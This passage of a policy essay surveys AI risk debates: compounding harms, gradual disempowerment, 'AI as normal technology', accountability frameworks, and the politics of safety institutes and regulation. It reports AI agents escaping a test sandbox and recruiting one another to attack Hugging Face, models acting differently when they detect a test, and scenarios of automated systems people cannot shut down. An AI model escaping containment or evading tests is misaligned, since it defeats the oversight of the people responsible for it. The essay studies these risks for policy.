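Harms can combine in this way without any company breaking its own rules. Suppose a city's small-claims court can hear 1,000 cases a month and normally receives 850. Three companies then introduce AI systems. Each company sets a limit on errors, as the airline did for its chatbot, and its system stays within that limit.

| System | Company's limit | Test result | Extra court cases per month |
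|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot that explains refund rights | Under 1% of answers wrong | 0.7% | 70 |
| A landlord's program that calculates deductions from deposits | Under 2% of calculations wrong | 1.5% | 50 |
| A legal assistant that drafts claims | Under 1% of drafts contain a false statement | 0.4% | 60 |

The legal assistant adds cases mainly because it works well enough that people who would once have given up can now sue. The court could cope with any two of these systems. With all three, it receives 1,030 cases a month, 30 more than it can hear, so after a year 360 cases are waiting.

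Delay also creates new disputes, because a landlord who knows that no judge will hear the case for months has less reason to return a deposit. If every 100 waiting cases lead to 10 new ones a month, the backlog reaches about 640 after one year and 2,650 after two. One additional judge hearing 50 cases a month would stop the growth if she started within five months. After one year the court would need two additional judges, and after two years, six.

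No company's compliance programme measures the combined effect of AI systems used by different organisations. An auditor would approve a shop, a landlord and a court even if their AI systems were together causing harm that none of them could see. The shop knows its chatbot's error rate, but not how many cases the landlord's program sends to court. The court knows its backlog, but may not know that AI is causing it.

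An overloaded small-claims court is not an existential threat. The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would require many institutions to weaken at the same time, including those that could hire more judges.

### Disempowerment without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which nothing has to collapse. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

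If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, institutions could prosper without people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one with automated police wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing orders. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Culture could also come to depend less on people. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but one spread by AI systems could survive.

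Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over what happens, from a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even the milder outcome could count as existential if it were permanent.

The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their labour. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to strike.

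In gradual disempowerment, institutions run smoothly without people, rather than breaking as they do in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. An observer looking for blackouts and market crashes might see only rapid growth and falling crime. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, so a developer's safety tests would find nothing wrong and an intelligence analyst would find no enemy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment is an existential risk that neither compliance programmes nor threat analysis, in their usual forms, would detect.

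*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of gradual loss of control, which it classifies as unintentional and caused by many actors. Much of the protection against it would have to come after a model's release, through decisions about where society uses AI and how people meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions it makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because any company or country that ignored them would gain an advantage. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

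### Could people stop it in time?

A slow catastrophe would require many things to go wrong. If it took eight steps, each with a 70 per cent chance once the previous step had happened, the probability of all eight would be about 6 per cent. But the same arithmetic makes any detailed scenario look unlikely, including the paperclip scenario, and there may be many routes to a similar outcome. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 6 per cent chance, the probability that at least one led to catastrophe would be 46 per cent. The routes are probably not independent, however, because one competent government could block several of them.

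It is also hard to say what would prove these arguments wrong. A crisis looks like evidence of accumulating damage, but damage may also be accumulating unseen in a year without one. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so rising wages wouldn't count against these arguments.

Governments that already depend little on their citizens' work provide better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which are funded largely by sources such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is an exception. It has a large oil income and has stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. There is no example yet of a government that hardly needs its people at all.

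Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would restrain the process. People organise when they lose their jobs or influence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 dispute with the studios. Countries also differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. The European Union, for example, may absorb the shock better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security.

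This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think competition would put those who resist at a disadvantage and AI-run security forces could suppress them. The machine-breakers lost, so their history doesn't settle whether resistance would work. Jedlička's alternative isn't very comforting either, because he thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause severe social conflict before any such system exists.

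In one case, people did repair a failure that no single company caused. In 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that people reversed the damage, but warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

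Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same crash. They cite the new circuit breakers it led to, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, as an example of how governments can regulate AI as new dangers appear. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, giving institutions time to adapt.

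*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread slowly, mainly because an invention has little effect until people build products with it, use them and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan's slides on the paper, published by the World Bank, give programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then people began using AI to make simple apps for themselves. The gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

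Adoption tends to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning is of little use to the doctor.

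Attackers, however, don't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

They want most of the defences to lie outside the model, because a model usually can't tell what its user intends. A persuasive email about a bank account could be part of an honest marketing campaign or a fraud. The email provider can judge better, because it can see that the sender has written to 50,000 strangers from a new address. For biological attacks, the defences include checks on orders for synthetic DNA and controls on dangerous materials. These measures also work against an attacker who doesn't use AI.

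Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and prefer it to non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best restricted ones. To enforce a longer delay, governments would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control where researchers travel. They call such measures "extraordinary" interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary, in their view, if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject every measure of this kind. They regard American controls on chip exports as modest, and think that voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

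If critics of the distinction are right, extreme risks don't need a method of their own, because the same patches and backups protect a hospital from a teenage hacker and from a hostile state. But the AI developer's compliance officer still wouldn't be in charge of extreme risks, because most of the work falls to software makers, hospitals, laboratories and public agencies, and somebody has to pay them to do it.

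Resilience also appeals to some security specialists. Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation that often works on defence, makes it a core part of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). Calling AI "normal" still leaves room for regulation. A review in Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

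### Does the argument survive 2026?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI safely even if its goals differ from theirs. The disagreement about superintelligence matters most. Resilience means withstanding harm and recovering from it, but if a system could outwit all the defenders at once, there might be nobody left to recover. Relying on resilience is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks such a system is impossible, but not for someone who expects one within ten years.

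The other premises are easier to compare with events. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay of May 2026 responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepts their view of its economic effects. Thompson cites average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, and concludes that the economy so far looks as it would if AI were a normal technology. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they also fit gradual disempowerment, which could begin with years of prosperity. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, describes AI as spreading rapidly across states, companies and other groups. Both descriptions can be true, because access to a model, which may be nearly all an attacker needs, can spread in a day, while useful work with it spreads over years.

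Events support the claim that restrictions don't last. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and sceptics were soon pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. But even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 software flaws, defenders repair 2,000 a month, and attackers get an equally good model either immediately or four months later. One way to measure the danger is to add up the flaws that remain open each month after the attackers have the model:

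| Repairs per month | No delay | Four-month delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25,000 flaw-months | 1,000 flaw-months | 96% |
| 200 | 250,000 flaw-months | 211,600 flaw-months | 15% |

The same delay prevents nearly all the exposure if defenders work fast and very little if they work slowly. Restriction and resilience therefore depend on each other. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a delay achieves little by itself, but fast repairs also help much more if attackers have to wait.

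Their comparison with older security tools now looks weaker. They point out that automated tools had long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders had the same tools and used them to make software safer. But Mythos Preview found a flaw that such tools had missed in five million runs. Defenders can use the new models too, as Anthropic's partners did, but schools and small hospitals may have nobody to do so.

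The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to reconcile with the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer or organisation had adopted them, so slow adoption couldn't have prevented the attack. A defender of the essay could reply that ordinary security lapses let the agents out, but those lapses don't explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack.

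Resilience also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that public agencies would have to find money, cooperate and build warning systems, and that the US government isn't known for doing such things well. In May 2026 they could point to little more than a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks. The two criticisms of the distinction conflict here, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on courts, regulators and public services to adapt to AI, and these are among the institutions that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. expect AI to weaken.

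### Frameworks that cover both kinds of risk

Several researchers have tried to put ordinary and existential risks into one framework. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms by who is accountable rather than by size. They ask whether one group created the AI, and whether that group expected a major effect on society, foresaw a serious risk, intended harm, or was acting for a state. The answers give six types, each of which can include harms of very different sizes. The examples in the table's first row come from Critch and Russell's own stories, and most of the others are illustrations.

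| Type | A limited harm | An extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular is responsible | Employers and police rely on the same predictions of who will be arrested, and innocent people can't find work | Automated companies trade mostly with one another and use up the water and farmland that people need |
| The effect is bigger than the creators expected | A free app turns out to be addictive | A research model leaks and spreads beyond anyone's control |
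| The effect is worse than they expected | A popular product creates problems for people who don't use it | A system that runs vital services pursues the wrong goal |
| They foresaw the harm and accepted it | A company profits from misinformation | A developer releases a model that it knows could help start a pandemic |
| Criminals use AI as a weapon | A gang attacks a hospital | Terrorists release a new virus |
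| States use AI as a weapon | Police spy on protesters | A war between nuclear powers escalates |

In the story about automated companies, which Critch and Russell call the "production web", each company replaces its managers with software because its competitors have done so. Products become cheaper and most people live better for a while. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for food and can't safely shut them down. Much as in the story about arrests, many organisations each make a sensible choice and nobody is responsible for the result.

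The scheme helps identify whom a law should address, but some cases fit it badly. If the attack on Hugging Face had harmed society on a large scale, its type would depend on what OpenAI had foreseen. The company knew that its models were dangerous in general, which suggests that it foresaw the harm and accepted it. Critch and Russell call this type "willful indifference", which seems a poor description of a company that had built a sandbox to prevent the harm. But OpenAI hadn't expected its agents to recruit one another, which suggests that the effect was worse than expected. A lawyer would want to know which type applied before deciding on a penalty.

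Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the split between researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), because decisions about today's systems affect what people can do about later ones. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. A biological attack aided by an existing model would be near and extreme, while small errors by a future AI doctor would be distant and mild. Calling a risk "long-term" therefore doesn't specify which of these features makes it less urgent.

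In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas looked for a way for people to cooperate without settling the argument. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, a campaigner against biased lending and a researcher who fears extinction could both support a law that lets independent experts examine a model. The campaigner wants to find out why the model rejects certain applicants, while the researcher wants to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

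A shared framework would change what people record. A regulator could require companies to report every incident in the same format, from a chatbot misquoting a refund policy to an agent escaping from a test, and then look for patterns across companies. It could also ask courts, election offices and hospitals whether AI was adding to their work. In the small-claims court example, such a survey would have linked the backlog, which no single compliance programme measured, to the three companies while one more judge was still enough to handle it. If each extra case cost the court $200, the city could then have charged the companies a total of $36,000 a month, as an ordinary expense, and used the money to hire the judge.

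A common reporting form would change much less about the response to an attack. The police would still have to find a gang that was planning to release a virus, and the form wouldn't give the developer any power to arrest them.

Agreements of the kind Stix and Maas recommend are also fragile when money is short. A regulator with 20 specialists has to decide how many will test for biological weapons, how many will study biased lending and how many will watch the courts. The campaigner and the researcher who supported the same law would probably disagree about how to divide the staff, and would have to return to the argument they had agreed to set aside.

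## Whose interests does the distinction serve?

A regulator deciding how to divide its staff between biased lending and biological weapons would hear from AI companies, security agencies, campaigners and academics who need grants, all of whom could gain from its choice. Critics accuse the companies of using extreme risks to draw attention away from present harms, to loosen safety standards for military systems, and to burden smaller competitors with costly rules.

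Each accusation combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect, and one can be true without the other. An executive might warn of extinction cynically without distracting anyone, or warn sincerely and still lead legislators to neglect biased lending. A warning may also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. From the 1950s, tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about a future catastrophe instead, and observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of a disaster. In his view, talk of catastrophe makes discrimination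 and deepfakes look minor, and suggests that only the people who built such powerful systems can control them.

His evidence about motive is mainly that executives didn't act on their warnings. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives observed it. But a company that stops alone mostly helps its rivals, so executives might have carried on whether or not they believed the warnings. OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Time magazine reported that June that the company had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Three weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive had signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

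Other evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. More than 350 people signed that statement, including academics with no product to protect. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A prospectus has to tell investors why they might lose money, so it is an unlikely place for marketing, although lawyers also include remote dangers to protect the company from lawsuits. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also interrupted expensive work over safety concerns. Motives probably differ between executives, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies ever agreed on a plan.

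His evidence for the effect is the order of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

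This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account, but other people were lobbying too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation. European developers such as Mistral had pressed for this, citing competitiveness rather than extinction. The Act as adopted in 2024 regulates AI in hiring, lending and policing as well as systemic risk, so European law still addresses present harms. Kayser-Bril may be right that those rules would have been stronger without the talk of extinction, but showing this would take drafts, minutes and meeting records that connect it to the weaker provisions.

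Barrett and Hendrix (2023), in *Safeguarding AI*, set a similar priority without accusing anyone of deception. Writing for New York University's Stern business school, they argue that governments should deal with present risks first because this is the best preparation for any existential ones. A government that has never made a company test a chatbot before release will have no inspectors, legal powers or experience when a much more dangerous system arrives. Barrett and Hendrix want companies to prove that their systems are safe and effective for the intended use before releasing them, and federal agencies to enforce existing laws.

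The argument works well where both kinds of risk need the same institution, but less well for measures that a present-harms programme would never require, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Barrett and Hendrix also assumed that the models of 2023 posed no existential threat, which is little guide to those of 2026. Their list of eight immediate risks includes cyberattacks on banks and power plants, so "near-term first" wouldn't have kept governments from working on at least one extreme risk.

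*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' emphasis on existential risk encourages investment in digital industries while poorer countries bear the costs. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate language models. It also considers the usual list of immediate harms inadequate for these countries, so shifting attention from existential risks to immediate harms would not resolve its objection, since both lists are Western.

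### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The distraction argument often includes the psychological claim that people who hear about extinction will care less about bias or job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

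Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

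The two political scientists had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if headlines had no effect whatever, three or four of 69 tests would probably look significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so they also calculated results corrected for the number of tests. These were the effects of the existential headlines:

| Rating | First measurement | Third study | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
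| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 | Both times |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 | First time only |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 | Neither time |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 | Neither time, though the first came very close |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. Only the 0.42-point fall in the last row looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the third study. That study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. People in all its groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

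Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Someone who seriously imagined human extinction would hardly score it the same as biased software. Many participants may not have imagined it, in which case the five headlines were a weak test of the effect of real fear.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.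 The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

A survey participant can rate both risks 8 out of 10, but an institution has to divide its time and money between them. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 12 days a year for hearings on AI and increases the time it spends on extreme risks from 2 days to 8. The time for present harms would fall from 10 days to 4, even if every member were as worried about bias as before. Parliament, alarmed about extinction, might instead give the committee 30 days, in which case it could spend 20 on extreme risks and still have 10 for present harms. A researcher could find out which happens by comparing hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after the warnings of 2023, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to do.

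In a separate survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise people, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, a company that feared public pressure might prefer the public to talk about extinction, because such talk leads to little action. That would be a different kind of distraction, which asking people how worried they are would not detect.

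### Weaker safety standards for the military

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the danger lies in bringing AI companies and security agencies closer together. They work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the industry. They begin with how engineers decide that a nuclear power station is safe enough.

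Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much of it to accept, which is a job for society. The accepted amount becomes a threshold, and engineers must show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays within it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, roughly the risk people already accepted in daily life.

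They often express the requirement as a safety integrity level. A protective system at level 1, the lowest, may fail 1 to 10 out of every 100 times it has to act, while one at level 4 may fail 1 to 10 out of every 100,000 times.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of this discipline and discarded the content, which they call "safety revisionism":

| Term | In safety engineering | As AI companies use it |
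|---|---|---|
| Safety | A system does not harm people or its surroundings in use | A model follows human intentions, or its dangerous capabilities don't spread |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets an agreed threshold for a specific use | A way to set the target, or an argument that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached |
| Red-teaming | A realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds | People trying to get harmful output from a model |
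| Evaluation | Tests of whether a system is fit for its particular task | Scores on general tasks |

Companies say that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. General test scores seem to show that the models are ready for military use, but a model that solves puzzles may be useless for identifying targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular design of aircraft, never vehicles in general. The US Defense Department created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force tested general capabilities instead of applying established military standards, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

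They cite Israel's war in Gaza as an example of the possible consequences. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models make many errors in Arabic. The results could feed into other systems that recommended targets, and errors accumulate along such a chain. If translation, identification and an estimate of nearby civilians are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. This 27 per cent failure rate would not meet even safety integrity level 1.

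Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on thresholds, including how many deaths are acceptable, whose safety counts, and whether human-rights law or the law of war applies. They don't propose a number of their own, and they accept that agreement could take decades. Until then, they want armed forces to keep their existing standards and to test each system for the job it will do.

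The best reply is that company frameworks mostly address a different question. An engineer can measure how often a brake fails in a known vehicle. A developer who wants to know whether strangers could use a chatbot to make a weapon has no fixed setting in which to measure a failure rate, so it tests what the model can do. This justifies using capability tests to study misuse, but not to approve a targeting system, which has a known user and a known task. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such a system failed less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. This would be expensive but possible, provided the trials resembled battlefield conditions.

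Khlaaf and Myers West can point to a real commercial interest as evidence of motive, since OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024. They also show that the words have changed meaning and that armed forces use poorly tested AI. But armies rushed unproven technology into use long before anybody spoke of AI safety, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify a system that failed the old standard and won approval because of the new vocabulary. As they point out, though, companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them, so an outsider would have trouble finding such a system even if there were many.

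### The renaming of the British and American institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of the public bodies that test frontier models. Critics saw this as the point when security displaced all other concerns.

On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that his department's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute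 in Move to Rebrand*, the center's tasks include working on voluntary standards, running unclassified tests for national-security risks, and searching for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What left | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as a stated aim |
| What stayed | Tests for weapons, cyber and other serious risks | Evaluations, voluntary standards and agreements with companies |
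| What gained weight | Crime, through a team shared with the Home Office | Foreign models, and resistance to other countries' regulation |
| What the minister said | The work "won't change" | Innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" |

The British remit includes fraud but excludes bias, although banks manage both through compliance programmes, so it doesn't follow the distinction between existential and manageable risks. The difference is that fraud involves a criminal. The government seems to have selected risks by whether they involve an adversary, and dropped those that don't.

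Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* feared a turn from safety to national security. Fortune suggested that Kyle was echoing the Trump administration, which had just urged Europeans to be less cautious about AI. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services, so the government was seeking to work with a company whose products its institute tests. None of this proves why Kyle acted. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He didn't compare their budgets or staff with the institute's, so it is unclear whether work on bias lost resources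 or only moved to other programmes.

Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations", which is nearly the reverse of the critics' complaint. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the body's main role stayed largely the same. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the administration's new name for AI. It receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

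The two bodies' publications since then are better evidence than their names. In September 2025 the American centre evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. The result may well be correct, but American companies would also like their customers to hear it.

The British institute has published unfavourable test results for American companies' models. In November 2026 it also published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about loss of control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports the institute's view that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will work for much more capable systems. The institute also thought, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster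 than people's ability to oversee them. Its renaming therefore hasn't stopped it from warning about a danger that involves no foreign enemy. Such warnings are consistent with Kyle's letter, which mentioned risks from the models themselves.

The AI Security Institute's position changed again in July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without mentioning security. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate situation as calls for regulation grow louder. It depends on companies' goodwill to get their models, so it may hesitate to demand rules they oppose.

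### What a security label costs

Scholars who write about securitisation worry more about what officials may do once they call something a threat to national survival than about the label itself. One concern is secrecy. If a classified test shows that a model can disable a type of hospital equipment, the agency may withhold the result, either to avoid helping attackers or to exploit the flaw itself. Hospitals then can't protect themselves against the flaw, and nobody outside the agency can check whether the test was sound.

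Treating AI as a matter of national survival can also lead governments to rush testing. Suppose a government believes that a rival is four months behind, and a thorough test of a new military model takes six months. An official who thinks of the model as ordinary equipment will finish the test, but one who thinks that national survival depends on the lead may cut it short. The rival then has the same reason to hurry, so both countries end up with worse-tested systems and neither gains on the other.

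Public scrutiny also becomes harder, because legislators, journalists and courts usually get less access to security work. The British institute is still open to some scrutiny. A parliamentary committee received Kyle's explanation within ten days of the renaming, and the public can read the institute's letter to Burnham. But the institute published that letter because Burnham asked it to, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and a prime minister who found the warning inconvenient might not have asked.

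Defenders of security agencies make the strong counterargument that some tests, such as those on nuclear weapons, require classified knowledge. Kyle wrote that the institute works with the defence ministry's laboratory on models' scientific capabilities and with the national cyber-security centre.

The need for classified knowledge justifies keeping the questions and correct answers secret, but not the standard, the number of tests or whether the model passed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, conceals the details of its mock attacks on power stations but reports publicly to Congress each year on how the exercises went. An AI institute could do much the same. The American centre's evaluations are supposed to be unclassified, so the US government already accepts that much of this work can be public.

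### Rules that only large companies can afford

If a law requires every developer to hire auditors, write frameworks and run months of tests, the cost will be similar for large and small companies. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. A large company might therefore welcome such a law, and might talk about catastrophe to get it passed. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has its own interest because it invests in young AI companies, campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that the bill would harm start-ups.

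Legislators had anticipated the objection. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt the company that earns $50 million from most of that law's duties. Few small companies would reach the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations anyway, because that much computing costs about $140 million if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Another $10 million would be a nuisance for a company that can pay this, but the cost of the chips is the main barrier.

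The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and counts only computing power, so it's more likely to apply to a developer with little revenue. A licensing system would be a bigger obstacle than either. If approval took a year, a start-up might run out of money, while an established company could rely on income from its existing products.

The companies' lobbying can't be explained simply as self-protection. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for regulation in May 2023 and proposed licences for the most capable models, though Barrett and Hendrix noted that he also signalled that OpenAI would keep releasing powerful products with or without regulation. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they did not expect its rules on extreme risk to benefit them. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks after amendments, and it endorsed SB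 53 in 2025.

Anthropic's support for the law is consistent with both commercial self-interest and belief in its own warnings. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires one, and it gains if less careful rivals have to pay for theirs. The effect on competition would be easier to establish than Anthropic's motive, for instance by checking whether developers slow down, sell themselves or move abroad as they approach $500 million in revenue. The state laws are still too new to have produced such evidence.

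Revenue thresholds also don't apply to rules that large companies write themselves. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to develop testing standards together. If those standards are designed for companies with a separate internal testing team and a specialised board committee, a developer with 40 employees may struggle to meet them, and its customers may insist on them even if they aren't legally required. Classified testing could exclude more companies, because it requires secure premises and staff with security clearances. A large American developer can arrange both, but a start-up may not be able to and a foreign competitor may not be allowed to.
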